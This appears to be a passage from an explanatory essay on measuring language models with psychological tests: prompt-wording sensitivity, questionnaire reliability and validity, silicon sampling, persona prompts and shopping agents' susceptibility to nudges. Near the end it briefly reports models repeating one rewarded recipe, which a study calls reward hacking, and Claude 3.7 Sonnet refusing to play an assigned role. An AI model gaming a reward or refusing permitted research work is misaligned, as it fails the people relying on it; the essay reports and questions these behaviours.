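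They found that this happened because, with the new labels, the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. In a balanced experiment, this habit would have produced no preference, but Takemoto's program had distributed the scenarios unevenly. Among those that contrasted pets with humans, Case 1 spared the pets 6,278 times and the humans 2,039 times. A model that always chooses the first option will therefore seem to prefer pets, and one that always chooses the second will spare the humans three times out of four, even without the descriptions of the accidents. Psychologists routinely balance the order of options to prevent this.

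When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, some small models showed almost no preferences. Larger models, including GPT-4, showed several, but many differed from those in the original study. Oh and Demberg then tested four open models on 16 versions of the prompt. The only change in one version was to turn the instruction "Respond with one word only" into a question. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, changed its answer in 16% of scenarios on average when the labels stayed as Case 1 and Case 2, and in 25% when they were letters. It gave the same answer to all 16 versions in 12.6% of scenarios, while LLaMa2-7B-chat did so in none.

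These percentages probably overstate the effect of wording. The temperature was 0.6, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A model that chooses one of two options 80% of the time will give different answers in 32% of pairs of identical runs, and only changes beyond that baseline are due to the prompt. Agreement on all 16 versions is also a strict standard. If each of the 15 alternatives independently changed 5% of the answers, only 46% of scenarios would meet it.

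Oh and Demberg also gave the models an easy choice between killing some pedestrians and sparing them. Accuracy was high across the different prompts, as the formula predicts when the content strongly favours one answer. They conclude that the models can follow the instructions but lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. The first claim is convincing, but the second goes further than the evidence, because a model that could weigh the options but found them nearly equal would also give unstable answers.

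### Thirty-two versions of one question

It is hard to say what an unbiased answer to a moral dilemma would be. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, avoided this problem by using randomly chosen items. They showed GPT-4 three sets, such as three groups of five countries, and asked whether the second or the third was closer to the first. Since the sets were random, an unbiased model would choose each about half the time overall.

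Each question had 32 versions, made by varying five things: whether the labels were letters or symbols, the order of the labels, the order of the sets, whether the wording was "closer" or "farther", and whether the prompt requested an explanation. At temperature zero, GPT-4 chose whichever set came first 63% of the time and chose label B over label C 74% of the time. When the question was which set was closer and set B came first, it chose B 92% of the time. A user who typed the most natural version of the question would therefore almost always have got the same answer, whatever the sets contained.

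Attempts to remove one bias often increased another. Replacing the letters used as labels with unusual symbols made the labels matter less, but it raised how often GPT-4 chose the first set from 54% to 73%. Asking for an explanation lowered GPT-4's preference for the first set from 68% to 58%. Telling it that the order and the labels were random made almost no difference, but telling Llama 3.1 the same thing made it favour the second set instead of the first.

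Taking the majority answer across all 32 versions worked much better. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 then chose each set almost exactly half the time. This balance is partly built into the design, because each set comes first in half of the versions. A model that always chose the first set would also look perfectly balanced, but its answers would be worthless. Brucks and Toubia recognise that an unbiased answer can be as uninformative as a coin toss. They also tested single words, comparing GPT-4's answers with a rough numerical measure of similarity, and found that the majority answers were more accurate too.

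### People also react to wording

People are also sensitive to small changes of wording to some extent, which makes this less of a difference between studying models and studying people. Survey researchers have known for decades that people can answer equivalent questions differently, and that the order of the options affects their answers. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) point out in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* that researchers have largely assumed, without checking, that only language models are so sensitive to how an instruction is worded. A study that reports changes in a model's answers without testing people on the same versions can't show that the model is less consistent than people.

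Tjuatja and colleagues directly compared models with people using survey questions. As Oh and Demberg describe the study, the models' answers changed significantly after typing errors and randomly altered letters, which are known not to affect people's answers. Lin adds that the effects are hard to predict from the test's subject. Researchers can prepare for people's tendency to favour an early option on a list, but they would struggle to predict which way a model will lean when the option labels are changed to percentage signs and asterisks.

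Individual differences also make a study on people less sensitive to wording. If the word "purchase" makes some shoppers slightly more willing to buy and others slightly less, much of the effect cancels out over 200 people. All 200 runs of a model use the same weights, so they share any reaction the model has to the word, and adding runs won't remove it. But the researcher can give the model all 32 versions in separate conversations, whereas a person would soon notice that she was answering the same question again.

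Some of this sensitivity to wording may be useful information about the question. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used texts that three people had sorted into categories, and found that a model's labels generally varied more between prompts when the three people had disagreed about a text. The pattern was significant for several models, including GPT-OSS 20B, but its strength and even its direction varied between models. Where the pattern holds, a change of label often means that the text is ambiguous, so a researcher should check whether people also disagree about it before blaming the model.

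### Measurements on newer models

The experiments by Sclar, by Oh and Demberg, and by Brucks and Toubia used models from 2024 or earlier, but later work shows that the problem persists. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character that separates the examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compared several equivalent wordings of an instruction for coding texts. Rearranging the clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to the other wordings, while replacing words with synonyms moved them by only 3 points, which chance could explain.

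In *Brittlebench*, the broadest recent study, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) edited the questions in performance tests without changing their meaning and tried the new versions on leading open and commercial models. These changes accounted for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. A single change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases.

Both figures may be less dramatic than they sound. Half of the variance is a small amount if a model gets nearly everything right, and rankings change easily when the best models are within a point of each other. The 63% matters to a researcher who wants to know which of two similar models is better, but much less to one who only wants to know whether either is good enough for a job.

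Whether the effect has shrunk depends on the kind of change. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, concludes that the effect has taken new forms. Users of GPT-3 had to choose and order their examples carefully. Later models may not need such examples, but they can still be sensitive to phrasing, the requested output format, how the user divides a task into turns, and the tools available. In Oh and Demberg's experiment, Llama 3.1 70B was far steadier than the older and smaller LLaMa2-7B-chat. In Brucks and Toubia's, GPT-4 favoured the first option more than GPT-3 did (63% against 53%). These studies use different tasks and measures, so they can't be combined into a single rate of improvement, but they do show that researchers in 2026 still have to check the wording of their own tests.

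### Three kinds of reliability

Psychologists call a measurement reliable if it is consistent, and they check this in three ways. Test–retest reliability is the agreement between scores when the same subjects take the same test twice. Parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between scores on equivalent versions of a test. Internal consistency is the agreement among items in one test that should measure the same property. Psychologists usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha, introduced earlier.

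A language model can do very well on one of these measures and badly on another. It usually repeats its answers to an identical prompt at temperature zero, so its test–retest reliability looks excellent. Asking the whole questionnaire in one conversation can raise internal consistency, as it did with the three questions about caution. The reversals after the labels were changed are failures of parallel-forms reliability, and the other two measures would not reveal them.

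Unreliable scores also limit what a researcher can discover. Suppose that she gives a questionnaire about thrift to a large number of models and compares the scores with how much each spends in a simulated shop. Each observed score $X$ is the sum of a true score $T$ and an unrelated error $E$, and the reliability $r$ is the share of the variance that comes from true differences:

$$r = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}.$$

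The error has no connection with spending, which we can call $C$, so it adds to the variance of the scores without adding to their covariance with spending. The observed correlation is therefore

$$\mathrm{Corr}(X, C) = \sqrt{r}\;\mathrm{Corr}(T, C).$$

Because the last factor cannot exceed 1, a reliability of 0.40 limits the correlation to $\sqrt{0.40} \approx 0.63$, apart from sampling error. Even if thrift completely determined spending, the questionnaire would appear to explain only 40% of the variation. If the measure of spending has a reliability of 0.70, the limit falls to $\sqrt{0.40 \times 0.70} \approx 0.53$.

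Lin compares his 0.40 example with the Big Five Inventory-2, a well-tested human questionnaire. Its test–retest reliability over eight weeks is between 0.76 and 0.84, which allows correlations of up to about 0.9. He reports that many measurements on language models fall well below these values under realistic conditions.

These coefficients compare subjects with one another, so they don't apply to a study of a single model, where there is only one true score. A researcher can still report how much the model's score varies between occasions, wordings and items, and whether that variation is small enough for her purpose.

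### Personality questionnaires

Researchers give language models personality tests more often than any other questionnaire made for people. The Big Five model describes people by their extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. In a typical questionnaire, the respondent rates how well short statements, such as "I am talkative", fit them, often on a scale from 1 to 5.

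The best evidence that such scores are stable comes from Huang and colleagues, whose work Lin reviews. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a Big Five questionnaire every two weeks for about four months, and the scores stayed much the same across two versions of the model. They also tried thousands of variations of the prompt, and the answers varied less than those of a human sample. These results count against any claim that a model's questionnaire answers are simply random.

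Gupta and colleagues found that a model's personality profile depended on whether the answer options were labelled with letters or numbers, and on the direction of the scale. Lin suggests that a model may answer familiar items consistently because it has learned what usually goes with them in text, and that this consistency can disappear when the phrasing is unfamiliar. Researchers could test this with newly written items, which are the usual check for overlap with the training data.

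Sühr and colleagues found a more basic fault. Models agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Psychologists use the term "acquiescence" for this tendency to agree with any statement. People show it too, which is why many questionnaires include reversed items, on which agreement counts against the trait. On a five-point scale, the score for a reversed item is 6 minus the answer.

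Suppose a model answers 4 to every item on a five-point extraversion questionnaire. It scores 4 on an ordinary item and 2 on a reversed one. If half the items are reversed, it averages 3 and looks moderately sociable. If none are, it averages 4 and looks outgoing. Repeating the same questionnaire every week will give the same score, but that score depends on how many of the items are reversed.

This tendency varies with the kind of question, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every test. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study in which models facing moral dilemmas answered "no" more often than "yes". The same models might therefore seem agreeable in one test and cautious in another.

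Acquiescence can also spoil the structure of a test. Psychologists use factor analysis to find groups of items whose answers rise and fall together across respondents. In people, items about talking and parties form one group, and items about order and deadlines another. Peereboom and colleagues looked for these groups in models' answers, but the human structure fitted poorly. According to Lin, the groups they found mainly reflected whether an item was reversed. Sühr and colleagues also found that the human structure fitted poorly.

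A simple case shows how this can happen. Take three items: "I am talkative", "I am quiet", which is reversed, and "I am organised". After the reversed answers have been converted, the correlations would look like this:

| Pair of items | If respondents differ in their traits | If they differ only in how readily they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Talkative and quiet (reversed) | strongly positive | −1 |
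| Talkative and organised | near zero | +1 |

In the right-hand column, being talkative correlates positively with being organised and negatively with not being quiet. A factor analysis would group the items by their scoring direction, but the average scores alone would not reveal this.

The comparison is also difficult because factor analysis needs respondents who differ. People in a sample already differ, but with a single model the researcher has to create the differences, for instance by assigning personas or changing the prompt. The resulting factors describe whatever she varied, so a failure to find the five human factors may be partly due to her choice of variations.

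In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) gave the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory to the whole series of Qwen 2.5 models, using simulated respondents who differed in name and title. Larger models scored higher on agreeableness and conscientiousness. The questionnaire cannot show whether they really act more considerately and carefully or are just better at recognising which answers make a good impression.

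### Why a stable score can measure nothing

A one-line program that prints "3" in reply to any question would be perfectly consistent from week to week and from one wording to another, but nobody would conclude that it had a moderate personality. Lin makes a similar point with a clinical thermometer, which shows its maximum reading every time it is put in boiling water. That reading repeats because of the thermometer's limits, and it gives little information about the water's temperature.

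Psychologists call the missing evidence construct validity, meaning evidence that a score reflects the property, or construct, it is supposed to measure. Lin draws on an account by Borsboom and colleagues in which the subject must have the property and changes in the property must cause changes in the score. A reliable score can fail both conditions, because reliability is only freedom from random error. For example, a model that agrees with every flattering statement makes the same error every time, so its scores can be reliable without being valid.

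A researcher can test the second condition more directly with a language model than with people. She could take two copies of an open model and train one to spend less in simulated shops, without using any text about thrift or personality. If the trained copy then scores higher on a thrift questionnaire than the untrained one, the questionnaire measures something connected with spending. If the trained copy reliably spends less but its score stays the same, she should stop using the questionnaire to predict what models buy.

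The evidence on existing questionnaires is mixed. Lin cites work in which a model scored low on extraversion but wrote very outgoing answers to open-ended situations. In a study by Zou and colleagues, people used chatbots for various tasks and then judged the chatbots' personalities. The chatbots' questionnaire scores correlated only weakly with these judgments, except on agreeableness. Brucks and Toubia found the same gap between self-description and behaviour on a smaller scale. GPT-4 wrote that the order and labels of the sets would not influence its answer, but their experiment showed that both did.

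### Tests built for models

One response is to write tests for language models from the start. Lin advises researchers to keep the core of a psychological concept, remove wording that only makes sense for people, and tie each item to something the model produces. For example, a conscientiousness item about keeping one's room tidy has no obvious meaning for a chatbot. Someone who wants to use a chatbot as an assistant could instead ask it to write a report that follows a dozen formatting rules, then count how many it still follows on the last page.

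Several such tests look promising, according to Lin. Ye and colleagues measured models' values from their free-form writing instead of from ticked boxes. The results largely matched the circular pattern that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz described in human values, where neighbouring values go together and opposite ones conflict. Lee and colleagues added detailed scenarios with a choice of actions to the usual abstract statements. The traits then correlated in sensible ways, with models that scored high on agreeableness, for example, scoring low on narcissism and related traits.

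If a model's answers to a values test show the same pattern as people's answers, that is weaker evidence that the test works on models than it seems. The training text presumably contains Schwartz's pattern, so a model could reproduce it without having values of its own. A model with real but unfamiliar priorities might not show the pattern at all.

A better way to judge a test is by whether its scores predict the model's behaviour on other tasks. Ma and colleagues adapted a test of implicit associations that psychologists use on people. They recorded whether a model linked 5,000 neutral words with positive or negative feeling. The scores correlated above 0.85 with the feeling expressed in text the model wrote later, which is very high for a psychological test. However, the two tasks are similar, since both concern the emotional tone of words. It would be more impressive if the scores also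 predicted something less similar, such as how a model replies to a customer who complains.

Researchers can also measure behaviour directly instead of using a questionnaire. A retailer that wants a thrifty shopping assistant could give each candidate model $50 and a shopping list, then compare the bills. The retailer doesn't have to settle whether a model can be thrifty in the human sense if it claims only that the assistant spends less in such tasks. Behaviour still depends on wording. Oh and Demberg cite research by Röttger and colleagues in which models gave different opinions when asked directly than when given a realistic situation. The shopping test should therefore resemble the requests that customers will send.

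Comparing a model's average score with a human average also requires that the same score mean the same level of the property in both, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. If models choose ratings near the top of every scale more readily than people do, a model that averages 4.2 and a human group that averages 3.8 may be equally agreeable.

### Many wordings as a random sample

Since no wording is neutral, researchers can test a sample of wordings. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument about language experiments in 1973. His colleagues would test a few dozen words on many people, but their statistics treated only the people as a sample, so their results might hold for new people but not for new words. The same criticism applies to a study that runs a single prompt thousands of times and draws conclusions about the underlying question.

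The calculation is the same as for the 20 grocery prompts, with wordings in place of products. Suppose that the share of "yes" answers to the $8 coffee averages 70% over all reasonable wordings, with a standard deviation of 12 points between wordings. If a researcher estimates that average from 200 runs of one wording, her standard error is 12.4 points. Running each of 20 wordings 10 times reduces it to 4.1 points, and the only extra work is writing the prompts.

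The effect of price on the share of "yes" answers is easier to estimate than the share at either price. Suppose she uses the same 20 wordings at $5 and at $8. If a wording raises the share equally at both prices, that increase cancels out when she subtracts one share from the other, so the only variation left between wordings is in the effect of price.

Comparisons between models benefit in the same way. Suppose that true differences between models account for 40% of the variance in their scores on one wording, and reactions of individual models to that wording for the other 60%. The reliability is then 0.40. If each model's score is an average over ten wordings, and its reactions to them are independent, the reliability rises to

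$$\frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.60/10} \approx 0.87,$$

and the limit on the observable correlation rises from 0.63 to 0.93. Sclar's finding that the best formats differ from model to model suggests that much of this error is indeed specific to each model.

How much a study gains from using several wordings depends on what it measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 10 prompts, 100 times each. The choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas the model produced. Creative prompts can differ in more than their wording, so paraphrases alone might account for less. A researcher can find out how much wording affects her measure by running a short pilot with a few wordings and a few runs of each.

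It is hard to decide what population the wordings should represent, because nobody has a list of every way to ask a question. Sclar's rules define such a list for formats, but not for paraphrases. If a language model writes the paraphrases, they may share a similar style and understate the variation, and some may change the meaning, so people need to check them. A retailer has an advantage over most researchers because it can take the wordings from real customers' messages.

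Political scientists who use models as survey respondents face many such choices at once. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh list every prompt that a reasonable researcher might have used, run them all, and calculate how much of the variation each choice accounts for. They applied the method to six models and three questions from a 2024 American election survey. Running every prompt also guards against the temptation to try many and report only the one that worked, which can produce support for nearly any hypothesis. This temptation hardly exists in research on people, but trying another 50 prompts on a model costs almost nothing.

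Sclar and colleagues want researchers to report the range of results across formats, but the range grows with the number of formats tried. The best and worst of 100 formats are typically about 5 standard deviations apart, compared with 3.1 for ten, so a more thorough study makes its model look less stable. The standard deviation doesn't have this problem. Researchers should also publish the results for each wording, because an average of 50% can come from a model that always picks the first of two options when half the wordings swap their order.

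## What instructions and assigned roles do

Instructions and assigned roles are meant to change what a language model does, unlike a paraphrase, which should preserve a question's meaning. They set the task and often specify who the model is and who is asking.

The instructions in the coffee experiment covered what to do, but not how much to care about three dollars, because each shopper already had her own view of that. Researchers usually worry that some participants skip the instructions. Many surveys therefore include an instructional manipulation check, a question that contains an instruction to ignore it and do something odd, such as clicking on the title. Anyone who answers the question normally probably hasn't read it.

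Developers train language models to follow prompts, so a researcher can end up prompting a model to show the disposition she wants to measure. If her system prompt begins "You are a careful shopper" and the model turns down an $8 coffee, she may have learned only that it can follow that instruction.

A strong instruction can also hide differences between models. Suppose that without the instruction, one model buys the $8 coffee 70% of the time and another 40%, and that the instruction lowers the score of "yes" by 3 units in both. When the scores are converted to probabilities, the models buy the coffee about 10% and 3% of the time. The difference between them shrinks from 30 percentage points to 7, which a small study would probably miss.

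### Saying too little or too much

Leaving the instructions out creates a different problem, and Lin describes the trade-off. A researcher who wants to measure a model's attitude to risk might ask it to choose between £50 for certain and a coin toss for £120. If she says nothing more, the model may treat the question as a sum, work out that the toss is worth £60 on average, and choose it. Its answer would then reflect the calculation rather than its attitude to risk. People seldom need to be told what such a question is for, because they share assumptions about psychology tests that a model may not. But if she tells the model to answer as someone who hates to lose money, it will choose the £50 because it is following her instruction, and she still won't have measured its attitude to risk.

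A sensible compromise is for the prompt to describe the task fully without telling the model what attitude to take. It can say how much money is at stake, who receives it and how to format the answer. Even then, it is hard to avoid suggesting an attitude, because details of the task can imply one. A model told that the money belongs to a pensioner will probably infer that it should be cautious.

### What an $8 price tells the model

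The price in the coffee study can act as an unintended instruction. A woman who sees the bag at $8 instead of $5 has the same income as before and remembers the same price from last week. For a simulated shopper, the model has to infer both details from the prompt, so changing the price in the prompt can change them too.

Gui and Toubia asked gpt-4o-mini to fill in some of these missing details: what the customer paid last time, what a competing product cost and how many days remained before the product expired. All three numbers rose with the price in the prompt. This pattern makes sense in the world the training text describes, where a shop that charges a lot for one thing tends to charge a lot for others. But it is a confound in an experiment, because a randomly chosen price should carry no information about the rest of the shop.

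An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that shoppers' willingness to buy depends on what rival coffees cost:

| | Rivals cost $5 | Rivals cost $8 |
|---|---|---|
| This bag costs $5 | 60% buy | 90% buy |
| This bag costs $8 | 20% buy | 60% buy |

If half of all shops are cheap and half expensive, an experiment that sets the price at random will find that 75% buy at $5 and 40% at $8, a fall of 35 points. Now suppose that the model, told only that the bag costs $5, assumes cheap rivals nine times out of ten, and that when the bag costs $8 it assumes expensive rivals nine times out of ten. It will buy 63% of the time at $5 and 56% at $8, a fall of only 7 points. In symbols, with $u$ for the rivals' prices, the experiment estimates

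$$P(\text{buy} \mid do(\text{price})) = \sum_u P(\text{buy} \mid \text{price}, u)\,P(u),$$

while the model replaces $P(u)$ with $P(u \mid \text{price})$. The word "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks a price that somebody sets, as opposed to one that somebody merely observes.

In the actual results, averaged over the 40 products, human purchases fell steadily as the price rose, but the model's purchases first rose and only later fell. The initial rise remained even when Gui and Toubia left out the unrealistic price of zero. The inferred expiry dates suggest one possible reason, since a product at a fifth of its usual price may look as if it is about to go off.

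Gui and Toubia argue that better models will not remove the problem. A researcher can use the same prompt to ask what a customer does when an experimenter sets the price at $8, or what she does in a shop where the price happens to be $8. These questions have different right answers, so a model's answer to the prompt can't be right for both. The logic is sound, but it doesn't show that the errors must stay large, because a better model might more often answer the question the researcher meant.

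Supplying missing details, such as the shopper's age and income, brought the model's demand curve closer to the human one but did not make the two match. When Gui and Toubia also fixed the price of a competing drink, the 500 simulated shoppers bought a Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and refused if it cost a cent more. Real shoppers often don't know what the competitor costs, but a model gives weight to anything the prompt mentions. In another test, they increased the number of facts about each person from 14 to 30, adding measures such as thrift, financial literacy and personality. The error fell at first and then rose.

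Extra detail can make a prompt more ambiguous. In Gui and Toubia's example, a customer has just read an article about sugar and sees a Coke with 39 grams of sugar, a price and a soda tax. The experimenter might be varying the article, the sugar or the price, and the model can't determine which from the prompt.

### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to give up blinding. They told the model that the experimenters draw the price at random from a stated range, and that each customer sees one price and doesn't know about the others. Predictions improved for every model they tried, by 1% to more than 60%. For gpt-4o-mini, the average gap between predicted and actual purchase rates fell from 53 percentage points to 40.

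That is still a very poor forecast. A guess of 50% for every product at every price could never be wrong by more than 50 points, so the original prompt did worse than that guess, and the improved one may have too. Further training on human answers helped far more. Gui and Toubia trained the model on three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. The average error was 13.4 points when neither the training nor the test mentioned the design, and 11.3 when both did.

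Stating the design helped more when the data also included records of Amazon purchases, which contain no cases of people deciding not to buy. The error rose to 23.3 points without the statement but only to 12.0 with it, presumably because the statement let the model distinguish the experimental data from the rest.

The remedy also changes the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts what customers will do. This doesn't matter to a shop that wants a sales forecast, but a researcher who wants to know how the model itself shops can't use the new prompt, because nobody will tell an assistant in a real shop that the prices are random. The improvement is also hard to interpret, since some of it may come from asking for a prediction rather than from describing the design. Testing both the customer and expert prompts, each with and without the design, would separate the two effects.

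### Simulated survey respondents

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) used a method they called silicon sampling, which relies on describing a person in the prompt. They wrote a short first-person backstory for each of thousands of real participants in American political surveys, giving details such as ideology, party, race, sex, income and age. GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, then continued the text by answering as that person.

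The backstories should correct for the fact that the people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of voters. If $b$ stands for a backstory, the share of people who vote a certain way is

$$P(\text{vote}) = \sum_b P(\text{vote} \mid b)\,P(b).$$

The model supplies the first factor, and a representative survey supplies the second. Suppose a model predicts that 30% of students and 60% of pensioners would buy the coffee. If its training text made it answer like a student 80% of the time, its estimate of the overall share would be 36%. With equal numbers of students and pensioners in the backstories, the estimate becomes 45%. The corrected estimate is only as accurate as the 30% and 60% predictions.

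Argyle and colleagues called the model's accuracy about such groups "algorithmic fidelity". In one test, people and simulated people generated by GPT-3 each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 judges evaluated the 7,675 lists. The judges guessed that a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's.

This shows that the simulated answers were believable, but not that they were accurate. One simulated strong Democrat described Republicans as ignorant, racist, misogynist and homophobic. A judge will find that list plausible because she expects it from a strong Democrat. If real Democrats gave more varied answers, she could hardly tell from a handful of lists. The backstories also supply much of what the method is supposed to reveal. A model given "I am a strong Republican" needs little knowledge of American society to predict that person's vote.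 A fair test would compare the model with a rule that predicts the vote from party alone.

Later results vary widely, and *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes several. In 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human answers, Maier and colleagues had models reply in free text and converted the replies into ratings. The simulated product rankings agreed with the human ones about 90% as well as people's answers agree with their own when they are asked again. With questions from a large European survey, adding a country's name to the prompt raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, but accuracy differed widely between questions. Results for experiments are similarly mixed. Gui and Toubia cite a project by Hewitt and colleagues on 70 American studies, in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated with the real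 ones at 0.85 but were systematically too large.

Researchers running these simulations usually treat each call to the model as one respondent, so they expect 200 calls to yield 200 draws from the range of opinion. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a case in which a model gave the same answer in all 200 calls, even though it correctly put the split at 70 to 30 when asked to describe the distribution. Reasoning step by step did not fix the problem. A researcher facing this problem should ask for the percentages, although she then has a single estimate and no simulated respondents.

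Newer models have not solved this problem. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a quick and a slow way of simulating respondents with GPT-5.4. The quick way was at least as accurate, but both differed meaningfully from the human samples. In their position paper *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) blame both the models and the design of the simulations. The design is a serious problem because it leaves so many choices to the researcher. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) singles out the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail and the way of presenting the rating scale. A researcher who already has the human results can adjust all of these until the simulation matches, but that match is weak evidence that the simulation will predict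 the next survey.

### The agreeable teacher

Personalities are the most common roles assigned to models after demographic ones. Researchers usually check such a role with a questionnaire. Models pass it easily because its questions are about the words in the prompt, and a test of their behaviour is harder to pass.

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, published in 1963, an experimenter told participants to act as teachers and punish a learner's mistakes with stronger and stronger electric shocks. The learner was an actor who received no shocks. At 315 volts he pounded on the wall and then fell silent. Of the 40 participants, 26 continued to the end. Aher and colleagues simulated the experiment with an older model, and 75 of the 100 simulated participants continued to the end.

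In *Assessing Social Alignment*, Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) also varied personality. They listed the traits of "The Teacher" at the start of a story, had models continue it, and ran each version 50 times. The table gives the average shock level at which the teacher withdrew, so a higher number means more obedience.

| Model | No traits given | Least agreeable | Most agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
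| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 33.9 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.6 | 27.1 | 15.4 |

An earlier study cited by Zakazov and colleagues found that more agreeable people gave stronger shocks, the opposite of the pattern in the models. More conscientious people also gave stronger shocks, but conscientiousness made no significant difference in the models. When GPT-4o played the most agreeable teachers, it always stopped before the learner pounded on the wall, and the result was much the same with a rewritten introduction. Yet the models had consistently shown the personalities assigned in the prompt on a 300-item questionnaire.

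This seems to be because the models treated "agreeable" as meaning "good", since the most agreeable teachers in their stories apologised and worried about the learner. An agreeable person in Milgram's laboratory probably also wanted to oblige the man in charge, who was standing next to her. The models wrote the character that the adjectives describe, but people who score high on agreeableness do not simply match that character.

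The comparison is not quite fair because the prompts described extreme personalities, while the human study compared ordinary people who differed moderately. An extraordinarily kind person might really walk out at the fifth shock.

Zakazov and colleagues' other experiment largely avoids this objection because it used nine strengths of each trait, from "extremely" low to "extremely" high. The models played the responder in the ultimatum game, who accepts or rejects a share of $10. More agreeable characters generally accepted more often, as agreeable people do. More open characters accepted less often, which is the opposite of what open people do. A stronger adjective didn't always produce a stronger effect, so a researcher can't assume that a model told to be "very open" will behave somewhere between one told to be "open" and one told to be "extremely open".

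Later training also affects how a model plays a role. With the same prompts, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was less violent than the May version and reacted more strongly to the instruction to be agreeable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept replying that it couldn't pretend, so the researchers had to leave it out.

### Shopping on someone's behalf

Many companies want a model to act for a customer, not to impersonate one. The customer may say only "buy me some coffee", which leaves the agent to decide what matters. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in a simulated web shop. Each agent looked at two similar products and put one in the basket. The experimenters could add a nudge below one product's name, such as "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people also made 50 choices each between the same pairs.

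The numbers below show how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being the choice.

| Feature | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Models with a larger effect than people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | 5.0 | 61.8 | 46.7 | 16 of 17 |
| Lower price | 9.4 | 24.5 | 32.5 | 14 of 17 |
| Nudge | 9.9 | 13.4 | 37.2 | 8 of 17 |

The evidence that models respond more than people do is strong for ratings, good for prices and mixed for nudges. The human figures are also uncertain, because they come from just 30 people and only the nudges had an effect that differed significantly from zero.

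The averages could also hide rigid behaviour in people. If 16 of 30 shoppers always took the cheaper product and 14 always took the more expensive one, the average preference for the cheaper product would be small, even though every shopper followed a strict rule. Runs of one model, by contrast, tend to follow the same rule. Since each person made 50 choices, the researchers could check whether individuals were as predictable as the models.

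When both products had the same rating, GPT-5's preference for the cheaper one rose from 24.5 points to 75.5. When the prices matched as well, the nudge added 53.3 points instead of 13.4. The models seem to compare ratings first, then prices, and turn to the nudge when the products are otherwise equal. These versions were not tested on people, whom a nudge might well also influence more when the products are otherwise equal.

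Cherep and colleagues call the agents strongly biased, but some of this behaviour looks reasonable. A rating is evidence of quality, and an agent that knows nothing about its customer has good reason to use it. The effect of product order is a better example of bias because the order gives no information about the products. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured whichever product it saw first by 89 points, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the second by 35.

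The experimenters then gave six of the models one sentence about the customer. When the sentence was "The user highly values recommendations from experts", the agents chose the product the expert recommended almost every time and largely ignored price and rating. When they were told that the user didn't trust experts, the recommendation had almost no effect. A customer who mentions wanting to save a little money may therefore get the cheapest coffee, even if its reviews are bad.

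Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had found a similar pattern with older models in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*. Players in their game chose among baskets of prizes and could spend points to see what was inside. When the game suggested a basket at the start, people took it 37% of the time, while the eight models took it between 62% and 99% of the time. The models differed less from people when a basket was marked as the default. People ended up with the default 88% of the time and two of the models about 90%, while several others always took it. Asking the models to reason first, or showing them examples of human play, did not remove their sensitivity to nudges. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback makes models likely to go along with whatever a prompt proposes.

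### Choosing a goal

All these experiments give the model a goal. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) left even the goal unspecified. Their game offers six potions, each with a secret recipe of two or four ingredients. In each of 144 rounds, the player picks a potion to attempt, chooses the ingredients in order and learns whether the recipe was right. The researchers don't tell players which potions to learn, or that a test on all six will follow. They compared 175 people with 50 runs of each of five models.

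People spread their attempts over the potions almost as evenly as possible. They brewed the right potion in 40% of rounds and scored 64% on the surprise test, although they weren't rewarded for learning the recipes. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game but much worse on the test, because they tended to find one recipe that worked and repeat it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people and learned nearly every recipe, but its runs varied less than people did. Unlike people, most of the models also favoured the first potion on the list.

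Molinaro and colleagues compare the repetition to "reward hacking", in which a system collects rewards without doing what its designers wanted. That seems harsh, because the game's designers didn't tell players what they wanted. A player who takes the task to be "brew potions successfully" does well to repeat a recipe that works. The prompt was vague in Lin's sense, and people and models filled in the missing goal differently. People may have assumed that the aim of a game with six potions was to learn all six, or they may have been curious.

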